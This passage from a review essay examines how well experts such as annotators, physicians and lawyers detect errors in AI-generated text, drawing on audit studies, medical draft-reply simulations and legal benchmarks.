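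Time was limited too. The whole project took a little over 400 hours of expert and in-house work. If all of that had gone into the test set, the first round of labelling would have averaged about 25 minutes per claim, and it probably took less. In early trials, the researchers noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then became less accurate, which is partly why the main study used a sample of each report.

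The same trials suggested that useful expertise can be very narrow. Someone who specialized in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes on a report about models that look up documents, even though both topics belong to language-model research. Adding a second annotator from a neighbouring area often did not help, because that person tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement but not accuracy. These observations suggest that a degree in the general field is a loose standard for this kind of work, though Huang and colleagues give no figures for them.

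### From labelling to auditing

In the second half of the study, the experts judged disputes about labels that already existed. Huang and colleagues call the procedure "audit-then-score". It works as follows:

1. An AI agent reads a claim in the context of its report, searches for evidence and produces a label with reasons.
2. If the agent's label differs from the existing one, an expert compares the reasons for each.
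3. The expert changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The revised labels become the starting point for the next round, in which a stronger agent checks the claims again.

The experts' own labels were the starting point. The researchers did not tell the experts how good each agent was, and warned them that both the agents and the existing labels could be wrong. The first audit used a general-purpose research agent running on GPT-4.1. The second used a checker that the researchers had built for the task, also with GPT-4.1, and the third used the same checker with GPT-5.

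The experts' accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% when they worked alone to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. These are the paper's "four rounds". Labeling every item unsupported would have beaten the experts' score after the first audit and come within two items of it after the second. The experts did clearly better than that only after the third audit.

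The final labels were right for 130 of the 143 items. Even if they were right for all 23 true claims, they must have been right for at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89%. Experts working alone could have caught at most 73%, so the hit rate rose. The false-alarm rate might have risen too, because experts who became more suspicious would have scored higher on a test with so many false items. Huang and colleagues do not report results for the true claims separately, and 23 claims would be too few for a precise estimate.

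### Did the experts just follow the model?

Copying the agent could produce a large gain if the agent was more accurate than the expert. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown that makes it possible to check this. Its totals match the first audit, and in numbers of claims it looks like this:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after audit | Hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
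| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The agent was right on 104 items (72.7%). The experts reached 80.4%, higher than if they had copied the agent every time. On 63 items, either the expert's initial label or the agent's was right, but not both, and the experts ended up with the right answer on 51 of them (81%). They corrected 32 of the 40 labels that they had wrong and the agent had right, and kept 19 of the 23 correct labels that the agent disputed. So the experts relied on the agent for most of their improvement, but they were selective about when to follow it.

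Other studies have found people less able to resist a model's mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking facts relied too heavily on ChatGPT's explanations. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found the same problem when they showed raters an AI system's label, explanation and confidence. Showing raters only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

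*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

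Huang and colleagues' experts were harder to mislead, perhaps because they knew the field, had already given their own answer and could compare reasons for both sides. The study did not vary these conditions one at a time, so it does not show which of them mattered. Its published breakdown also covers only one audit. The later agents were stronger, and the experts may have learned to trust them more.

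Experts also caught errors that an agent missed because its research was shallow. In one report on computer science, the agent accepted a sentence describing several sets of test questions as "multi-hop", meaning that each question requires combining several facts. The cited paper did use all of those sets, but a human annotator rejected the sentence because most questions in one of them, Natural Questions, ask for single facts. In another case, the agent found a paper that described earlier work in exactly the words needed to support the report. The annotator looked up the earlier work and found that the paper had described it wrongly.

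### Evidence or a second look?

The experts also saw the same claims repeatedly, and some people would correct their own mistakes on a second reading without any help. The study had no group that rechecked its labels without an agent, so it cannot separate the effect of rereading from the effect of the agent's evidence. In the first audit, the experts corrected none of the 16 items that both the expert and the agent got wrong. But the agent raised no dispute over these items, so the experts probably had little reason to look at them again, and the result doesn't show whether rereading alone helps.

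Besides prompting a second reading, a dispute identifies a particular sentence that may be wrong and usually gives a reason and a source. An expert working alone has to suspect an error, find the evidence and interpret it. In an audit, the agent has already done much of the first two steps. Amazon Science gives a similar explanation, contrasting an expert who starts from a blank page with one who compares two specific cases. Peisakhovsky and colleagues' reviewers had a similar advantage when they worked from a list of suspected errors in news summaries.

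The three audits took 34.5% of the experts' total time, or about half as long as the first round of labelling. Experts spent a little over half as long on each claim in the first audit as in the first round, and about 30% as long in the later audits. It would be useful to know how much experts would improve by spending the same extra time rechecking claims alone.

Huang and colleagues repeated the first audit with AI agents in place of the experts. Each agent judged disputes between its own labels and another agent's, and the resulting labels were always more accurate than those of the agent being checked. It made little difference whether the stronger agent judged the weaker one or the other way round. These findings give some support to the researchers' conclusion that the available evidence limited accuracy more than the judge's ability did.

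The experts' results fit this explanation. If they had settled every dispute in the first audit correctly, they would have had 127 of 143 right, or 88.8%, because both sides were wrong on the other 16. They finished with 130 right, so they must have corrected at least three of those 16 in later rounds, when stronger agents were bringing new evidence. Taking a fresh look at the claims could also have helped. These results don't show that expertise is unnecessary for auditing, since Huang and colleagues did not ask people from outside the field to judge the same disputes.

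### Errors in finished expert labels

Experts may also miss errors that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues used ExpertQA, an existing collection of questions written by experts and answered by language models, in which annotators had rated the factual accuracy of each sentence. They ran their checker on 100 sentences labeled "definitely correct" and 100 labeled "definitely incorrect".

The checker disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels. Fourteen of those 90 were for sentences that made no checkable factual claim, such as advice to narrow down a question. The researchers drew 30 sentences from the other 76 and gave them to experts in the closest fields, who did not see the original labels or the checker's verdicts. The experts sided with the checker on 28 of the 30. For example, they overturned a "correct" label on a sentence saying that an in-memory database "does not persist data on disk".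 Many such databases do save copies to disk.

If those 30 sentences were typical, experts would overturn about 71 of the 200 labels. Not all of these would be missed errors, because the original annotators had sometimes marked a true sentence as false. The new experts could also use search engines and language models, which may have led them to the same conclusions as the checker. ExpertQA does not record the evidence behind each label, so the original annotators may have had reasons that nobody can now examine.

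Whether an error counts as missed also depends on the instructions. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience checked claims from AI answers about the news against outside sources. They were told to mark a claim false only if there was clear evidence against it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. Huang and colleagues' experts could not call a sentence supported if any part of it was uncertain. An expert following the instructions would therefore accept a doubtful claim in the first study but not in the second.

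## Do physicians catch errors in medical answers?

Huang and colleagues paid their experts to look for errors, and the experts knew that part of the work was a test. Professionals who check AI text on the job usually have other work to do. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help physicians answer patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the physician edits it or sends it as it is. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how many mistakes physicians catch in such drafts.

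Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area took part in the simulation. Each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could change a reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

- One draft misspelled the name of a medication.
- Another gave out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
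- The fourth treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, although the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five addressed the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts. For each error, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the draft unchanged.

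The sample of 20 physicians is small enough that if 13 of them miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Biro and colleagues also had no comparison group of lay people or trained annotators. The physicians missed many errors, but we can't tell from this study how many more they would have missed without a medical education.

### Missing knowledge or missing attention?

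Primary care physicians learn the warning signs of blood clots and ketoacidosis in their training, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most of those misses. Physicians also know drug names, so they can spot a misspelled one if they read carefully. Lack of knowledge could explain the missed vaccination error, however, because official guidance on COVID-19 vaccines has changed repeatedly. A physician who had not kept up could have read the old advice closely and believed it.

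The two missed emergencies were also errors of omission. A physician had to compare the reply with the patient's message and make a separate diagnosis to find them. A physician focused on polishing the draft could easily skip that step.

For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error, but no more than nine sent the draft unchanged. At least four physicians therefore edited each faulty draft and left the error in it. They had read enough to want to change something, so carelessly clicking "send" cannot explain all of the misses.

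Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses, including overreliance on the tool, fatigue, and a failure to consider other diagnoses after reading a plausible one in the draft. They also note that most of the drafts were sound, which may have made the physicians less watchful. In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them by varying the workload or the share of faulty drafts. It also had no comparison group of physicians who answered the same messages without a draft. If such a group had recognized the ketoacidosis, the draft would be the likely cause of the misses.

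### When finding the error is the task

Doctors do better when someone asks them to look for a mistake. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of clinical texts that are either correct or contain one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Some came from medical exam questions, with a wrong answer written into the case. Others were real hospital notes in which medical students had replaced a phrase. Each replacement had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

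Two medical doctors reviewed 569 of the 925 test texts. They had to say whether each text contained an error and, if so, identify the sentence and correct it. The first doctor was right about whether a text contained an error 80% of the time, and the second 72%. Flagging every text in the test set would have been right 51% of the time. The doctors' results for each type of error imply that they flagged about 81% and 71% of the texts with errors. If the texts they read had the same share of errors as the whole test set, they also wrongly flagged about 22% and 28% of the error-free texts.

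These hit rates are more than twice the one-third rate in Biro and colleagues' study. Part of the gap is probably because the doctors here were searching for errors and didn't have to reply to a patient. But about half of the texts they read were wrong, compared with four of the 18 drafts in Biro's study, and contradictions in the hospital notes gave careful readers a second way to find the mistake. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from attention alone.

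The doctors missed roughly a fifth to a third of the errors, even though finding errors was their only task. They also flagged some texts for the wrong reason. On the hospital notes, the first doctor's accuracy was 76% in judging whether a note contained an error, but fell to 42% when the doctor also had to identify the right sentence. The second doctor's accuracy fell only from 77% to 71%.

In one exam case, the text has a woman with heartburn, tiredness and mild anaemia take a test for hidden blood in her stool. The reference answer is to refer her for an endoscopy, an examination with a camera. The first doctor objected only that she needed follow-up after an earlier cervical biopsy, and the second marked the text as correct. A study that asked only "Is there an error?" would have credited the first doctor with catching the error.

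False alarms matter just as much when comparing doctors with models. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, caught about 95% of the errors, more than either doctor. But its accuracy was only 67%, which implies that it also flagged about 60% of the correct texts.

Physicians have also audited AI-drafted patient messages for errors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), they flagged errors in 57 of 100 drafts, while two versions of an automated checker flagged 43 and 36. The physicians reported more problems with clinical reasoning than the checkers did and fewer with clarity and readability. They exceeded the checkers most in reporting recommendations that broke the clinic's workflow, which suggests they used practical knowledge of how care is organized as well as medical facts. There was no independent answer key, so some of the 57 could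 be false alarms.

### Does more medical experience help?

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared how three physicians rated the same answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" evaluator had four, and the "expert" was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23. Staff at a German university hospital and its affiliates had sent the questions to a drug information centre in 2023. The centre's physicians wrote one answer to each question, and ChatGPT 3.5 generated the other.

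| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality of information, ChatGPT (middle half of scores) | 2 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) |
| Median quality of information, physicians (middle half of scores) | 5 (5–5) | 5 (4–5) | 5 (4–5) |
| ChatGPT answers flagged as factually wrong | 32 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 39 of 70 |
| Physicians' answers flagged as factually wrong | 4 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 12 of 70 |
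| Median quality of language, ChatGPT | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The evaluators scored quality from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). All three gave ChatGPT's information a median score of 2, although the expert's scores tended to be lower. They preferred the physicians' answer for at least 68 of the 70 questions. Their agreement on quality was fairly high (alpha = 0.79), but much of that probably reflects the wide gap between ChatGPT's answers and the physicians'. They agreed less on whether an answer contained a factual error (alpha = 0.49). So a physician with one year of experience could recognize a poor answer about as well as a specialist, but disagreed with the specialist about which answers contained false statements.

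The advanced evaluator flagged fewer ChatGPT answers than the beginner, so the number of flagged answers did not rise steadily with experience. Each level had only one evaluator, so any of these differences could come from the individual rather than the level of experience. The expert also flagged the most answers by physicians, perhaps because the expert noticed more or applied a stricter standard. Some evaluators counted missing information as an error, and nobody had an independent list of the actual errors, so these figures don't show what share of the errors each evaluator caught.

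The evaluators could also tell which answers were ChatGPT's almost every time, although the researchers had removed obvious clues. ChatGPT's answers were longer, with a median of 186 words against 77. Knowing the source may have made the evaluators more suspicious, but some of ChatGPT's mistakes were serious. It described tazobactam, part of an antibiotic treatment, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

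*Using ChatGPT for Clinical Practice and Medical Education* reported a similar difference between students and experienced physicians. Medical students were satisfied with answers that followed their textbooks and sounded authentic, while more experienced physicians noticed weaknesses such as the lack of a treatment plan tailored to the patient. The study surveyed opinions, so it does not measure how many errors either group would catch.

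### How often do physicians agree?

If medical training led physicians to see the same errors, they would usually agree about whether an answer is adequate. The largest test of this uses data from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 to evaluate language models. Physicians read an answer and decided whether it met a stated criterion, such as referring the patient to emergency care when needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion.

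The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases. Nearly all the cases had exactly two graders, so agreement was about 77.5%. However, physicians judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.36.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade account for little of the disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in decisions, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the case or on chance, including any day-to-day inconsistency in a physician's judgement. Nobody graded the same case twice, so the study can't separate the effect of the case from chance. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no benefit from grading within one's own specialty, but this was a weak test because they had to guess each physician's specialty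 from the cases that person had graded.

Physician graders disagreed more often when a conversation left out information or was unclear, but not when the medical question itself had no settled answer. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases that a separate group of physicians had judged to lack context or be ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% of cases where the medical question was unsettled and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

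In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two separate groups of physicians graded the answers from 23 model runs on 250 cases. Agreement was substantial overall, but the weakest results often involved answers that were broadly plausible but omitted something important, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs the patient should avoid. The missed emergencies in Biro and colleagues' study were also omissions. A grader who mentally fills in the missing advice will probably pass such an answer, while another will notice that the advice isn't there.

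### Patients and physicians judging the same advice

Other researchers have shown the same medical answers to physicians and lay readers, which Biro and colleagues did not do. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 patients' questions and doctors' answers from a German advice website, and generated new answers with ChatGPT-4.0 in August 2023. Sixty-four patients and 15 specialists, three from each of five fields, then rated both sets of answers without knowing the source.

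At least one specialist considered 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers potentially harmful. The specialists gave these answers lower scores for usefulness (3.93 out of 5, against 4.59 for the others) and correctness (3.84 against 4.62). The patients found the flagged answers just as useful as the others. Recognizing the danger could require specific knowledge, such as that gallstones larger than three centimetres are more likely to lead to cancer.

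This is good evidence that lay readers overlook problems that concern some specialists, though the comparison favours the specialists. The researchers asked only the specialists about harm and correctness, and used the specialists' own warnings to decide which answers were harmful, so physicians who had just called an answer dangerous were bound to rate it lower.

The specialists also disagreed with each other. For 15 of the 16 flagged answers, only one of the three had raised a concern. Overall, they flagged these answers in 17 of 48 judgements (35%). If the warnings were right, most specialists missed the danger in their own field. If many were too cautious, the patients' failure to notice a problem is less worrying.

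Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked lay people more directly whether an answer was valid. Four physicians had graded the accuracy of 150 answers from GPT-3, an older model. In the main comparison, 96 people each read ten answers, drawn from doctors' replies and from GPT-3 answers that the physicians had graded high or low. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones.

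A "low accuracy" answer was not always wrong, because three physicians replying "maybe" and the fourth "yes" could put an answer in that group. The physicians also knew that the answers came from an AI system, which may have made them harsher. When three of them rated answers from doctors and AI, knowing which were which, they scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians, who were not shown where the answers came from, rated the two about equally. The groups were small and contained different people, but the result suggests that physicians' judgments of accuracy can depend partly on who they think wrote the answer.

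In *But it sounded confident*, lay participants often identified inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, but they could miss errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. People without medical training may therefore handle obviously dangerous answers well but still need a physician to check answers that sound reasonable.

### A busy reviewer and a fluent draft

Physicians may be less suspicious of AI text in their daily work than when they grade it. For *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The ophthalmologists wrote answers from scratch, edited drafts by GPT-4o, or told the model what to change. When they edited the drafts themselves, they changed only 34 of the 144 (23.6%).

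The doctors spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft, compared with 52 seconds to write an answer themselves. They spent about 50 seconds on the drafts they edited, so they must have spent about 21 on the ones they left unchanged. That is enough time to read the question and a short answer once, but not to look anything up. Most of the drafts were accurate, so leaving one unchanged was often right, and a low editing rate does not by itself show that the doctors missed errors.

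The doctors did worse without a draft. Colleagues who did not know how each answer was written rated 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with seven of the edited drafts and five of the drafts revised by instruction. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, and some left out necessary warnings. One told a patient who had just had surgery to resume daily activities, with no restrictions. If a hospital stopped using drafts because physicians miss errors in them, its patients could still receive answers with other errors.

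Physicians in real clinics have also used AI drafts less readily than one might expect from Biro and colleagues' results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes early hospital pilots in which clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one pilot, they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. Discarding a draft avoids its mistakes, but it also gives up any time the tool might save.

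When physicians do use a draft, it can influence their judgement. In another study in the review, six radiation oncologists answered 100 simulated patient messages. About 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited, and the physicians' replies became more alike when they worked from drafts. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 patient-portal conversations, in which AI drafts often included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that physicians had to catch.

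In Sharma and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists used their medical knowledge to catch an error in a reassuring answer that a patient would have had little reason to doubt. The patient's question was whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, and the model's draft answer was no. One doctor corrected this to yes, because some steps do use needles, and another told the model to delete the sentence.

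Another doctor read a draft that let patients wash their heads one week after surgery. The doctor normally advised waiting two weeks and noticed the difference, but sent the advice unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Medical training lets a reviewer recognize mistakes that patients would accept, but it does not ensure that a busy physician will reread the patient's message, look for what the draft leaves out, or correct advice that seems good enough to send.

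## Does judging a legal answer require a lawyer?

A legal answer usually cites the cases or statutes behind it, whereas an AI-drafted reply to a patient often gives advice without a source. These citations ought to help raters who aren't lawyers, because anyone can look them up. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, lawyers or people representing themselves have submitted AI-invented material to courts in nearly 1,000 documented incidents. A search of a legal database usually exposes a wholly invented case.

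Errors that involve real cases are harder to find. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools that write answers from documents they retrieve from a legal database. One of them, Lexis+ AI, answered that police may search parts of a car for a driver's wallet if the driver cannot show identification. The answer relied on a real California decision, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez*, a later real decision that overturned it. A rater who only confirmed that *Lopez* exists would have accepted the answer, but reading the decision would probably have been enough to find the error, even without a law degree.

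A rater can read the cited case and still miss an error. In another answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion case that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and which no court had overturned. A rater could open *Reynolds*, confirm that it still stood and pass the answer. Many Americans would know about the 2022 decision from the news, but few overruled cases are so famous.

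Court opinions also contain claims that the court does not endorse. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in content they created in the game *Second Life*. The opinion contains similar words, but the judge was describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. Law students learn to separate what a court decides from what it reports about the parties. A rater without that training could find the matching sentence and take it as proof that the answer was correct.

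### Correct answers with the wrong source

To deal with such cases, Magesh and colleagues judged each answer in two steps. They first asked whether it was correct, meaning accurate and relevant. If it was, they asked whether its citations supported it. They illustrate the labels with invented answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Source cited | Label | Overall result |
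|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes | None | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Any or none | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| Declines to answer | None | Refusal | Incomplete |

*Obergefell* recognized the right to same-sex marriage in 2015, while *Miranda* concerns police questioning. The answer that cites *Miranda* for this right makes a true claim, so a rater who checked only the claim would miss that the citation does not support it. The labels do not penalize omissions, so an accurate answer that only partly addresses the question still counts as correct.

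The researchers used their own legal expertise to label the answers by hand, with one of three labelers judging each answer. A fourth person then labeled a sample of 48 using only the written criteria, without seeing the first labels or discussing the task with the others. The overall results matched for 41 of the 48 (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. The criteria seem clear enough for a new labeler to apply, but two labelers who agreed could both have missed that a later court had overturned a case.

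The tools' error rates are out of date. On 202 questions between March and May 2024, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers, Westlaw's tool in 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, in 43%. LLRX describes a later evaluation by the testing company Vals AI of tools from July 2025. The legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and human lawyers 69%. The two evaluations measured different things, so they don't show how much the tools had improved. The lawyers in the second evaluation were answering questions, not reviewing answers, but a lawyer who would have answered a question wrongly would have trouble spotting the same mistake in a model's answer.

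### How lay people respond to legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 people in total. Participants read 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, each with one piece of advice written either by a lawyer specializing in that area or by ChatGPT-4o. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

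Participants who didn't know the source of the legal advice preferred ChatGPT's to the lawyers'. In the first experiment, 50 people gave ChatGPT's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In the second, the averages among 78 people were 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people who knew who had written each piece rated the two about equally (7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers). The remaining 110 people only judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written the advice. They did slightly better than chance, with a 59% probability of rating a lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than ChatGPT's.

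These ratings measure trust, not error detection. Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate, so participants who preferred ChatGPT's advice were not necessarily making a mistake. ChatGPT's advice was shorter, averaging 124 words against 170 for the lawyers' advice, but a readability formula rated its language as more difficult. The researchers suggest that participants may have taken complex language as a sign of quality.

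One of the questions shows how a lay reader could miss a legal error. Someone asked about a ticket their father had received under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and described an offence of causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of traffic orders for particular roads. If the lawyer was right, ChatGPT described the wrong offence. But each participant saw only one of the two answers, and nothing in ChatGPT's answer would have made a reader without legal knowledge suspicious.

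### People working with AI-generated legal text

In *Law or Flaw* (2026), Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek set out to study human review of AI-generated legal material. They randomly gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a real court decision or an AI summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer correctly or fully because it left out much of the case's nuance and depth. The study tested comprehension, since the students were not asked to find errors and those with the summary had no original to compare it with. But it illustrates how an omission can mislead a reader who sees only the AI's version.

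Law students have let a model's false statements into their own work despite their legal training. LLRX summarizes a 2025 trial in which Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students legal tasks to complete with or without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, without a legal database, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal documents, had about the same rate of hallucinations as students without AI. The Vincent AI group may have had fewer hallucinations than the o1-preview group because their tool made fewer errors, not because they caught more.

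Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota published another experiment in April 2026, with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
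2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions about the rule without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a new set of facts.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The group that used Gemini at the start wrote better first memos and finished them faster. They also did better on the second memo, when neither group had AI, so early use of the model did not seem to harm their understanding.

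The last task came closest to reviewing a model's output. The students had studied the sources and written the memo themselves, and they had to decide what to accept from Gemini. Many of the revised memos were modestly worse. AI use also tended to bring students closer to the average, improving the weakest work and sometimes harming the strongest. Some students must have accepted changes they should have rejected, even though they knew the material.

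Midwest Frontier AI gives no count of the errors that students caught, missed or introduced, and a memo can get worse through weaker arguments as well as false statements of law. The short time limit may also have mattered. Everyone revised with Gemini, so the experiment can't show whether 20 minutes of revision without AI would have gone better.

Neither Minnesota trial compared law students with people who had no legal training, and the undergraduates in *Law or Flaw* had a different task. These studies therefore cannot show how many more errors a lawyer would catch than a careful lay reader.

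### What a reference answer can replace

A rater with a reference answer does not have to work out the law alone. For *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, along with the professors' model solutions. Three of the researchers, each with a Swiss master's degree in law and doctoral training, scored 50 AI answers by how well they matched the solutions. Each took about ten hours, or 12 minutes per answer. In *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025), two licensed lawyers scored five models' answers to 87 Greek bar exam questions on their use of the facts, the articles of law they cited and their legal analysis. These lawyers also had the correct answer to each question and the articles it relied on.

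| | Raters | What they had | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | A fourth labeler against the original three | Written criteria | One of three labels for 48 answers | Kappa 0.77 |
| Fan and colleagues | Three legally trained researchers | Model solution | Score from 0 to 10 for 50 answers | Correlation 0.70, weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Two licensed lawyers | Correct answer and cited articles | Three scores from 1 to 10 for 435 answers | Alpha 0.74 |

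These figures do not show which group judged best, because the tasks and scales differ. Raters can agree more easily on one of three labels than on an exact score out of ten. Neither exam study had lawyers score the same answers without the solution, so the figures also do not show how much the solution helped.

The two figures for the Swiss exams differ partly because correlation ignores how strict each rater is. Weighted kappa takes strictness into account and gives more weight to larger disagreements. With the squared weights that Fan and colleagues used, the formula is:

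weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose one lawyer always gives two points fewer than another, and each lawyer's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5. Their scores have a correlation of 1, but weighted kappa is only about 0.76, because the average squared difference is 2² = 4 and the average expected by chance is 2.5² + 2.5² + 2² = 16.5. The Swiss raters differed by an average of 1.95 points, even though they had the professor's solution.

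A solution helps most when a rater can check an answer against it point by point. In one Greek legal question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient with pure acid from a mislabelled bottle. The correct answer is that the assistant is liable under Article 914 of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist under Article 922, which makes employers liable for damage their employees cause at work. A non-lawyer could probably check whether a model's answer names both people and both articles.

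The same rater would have more trouble with an argument that isn't in the solution. Raters for the Swiss exams had instructions not to penalize additional content if it was legally sound, and to penalize incorrect content according to its severity. A rater has to know or research the law to distinguish sound additions from incorrect ones. Splitting an answer into small claims would make additions easier to find, but the rater would still need that legal knowledge or research to judge them. The raters also noticed that models cited plausible but nonexistent laws and court decisions. Non-lawyers could catch many of these by looking them up.

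Some solutions are also open to disagreement. One Swiss question is whether the country's Private International Law Act governs an arbitration clause in a contract between two parties in Switzerland and one in France, when only the two parties in Switzerland are in dispute. According to the solution, which follows the Swiss Federal Tribunal, the country's highest court, the act does not apply because neither party to the dispute lives abroad, though this reading is disputed. A non-lawyer could use the solution to reject an answer that applies the wrong article, but would struggle to judge a well-argued answer that the act does apply.

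Fan and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace lawyers in grading answers against the solutions. They had three models score each answer and kept the lowest score. For each lawyer, they then checked whether the models' score or that lawyer's score was closer to the average of the other two lawyers' scores. The models' score was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the lawyer.

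This suggests that a good solution can supply much of the expertise needed for scoring. But the models' training may have covered some Swiss law, and two researchers with doctoral-level legal training had refined the models' instructions. The lawyers' disagreements also made the test easier to pass. A rule that gave every answer 3 out of 10 would have won about half of the comparisons.

A more detailed reference answer does not help every judge. Chlapanis and colleagues had their lawyers highlight the most important parts of each solution, then measured how well language models agreed with the lawyers about which systems gave better answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the highlights raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.72 to 0.86 but lowered that of Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, from 0.82 to 0.75. Non-lawyers might also vary in how well they use a detailed solution.

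### Who has to write the reference answer

Someone with legal expertise still has to write the solution. For *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), researchers at a graduate school of data science collected 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety law that the National Fire Agency had already answered. One question is whether an open corridor counts towards floor area when deciding if a storey is "windowless", which can determine whether the storey needs sprinklers. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey but relies on a separate building decree to define floor area. A rater who read only the fire-safety decree would not find the answer.

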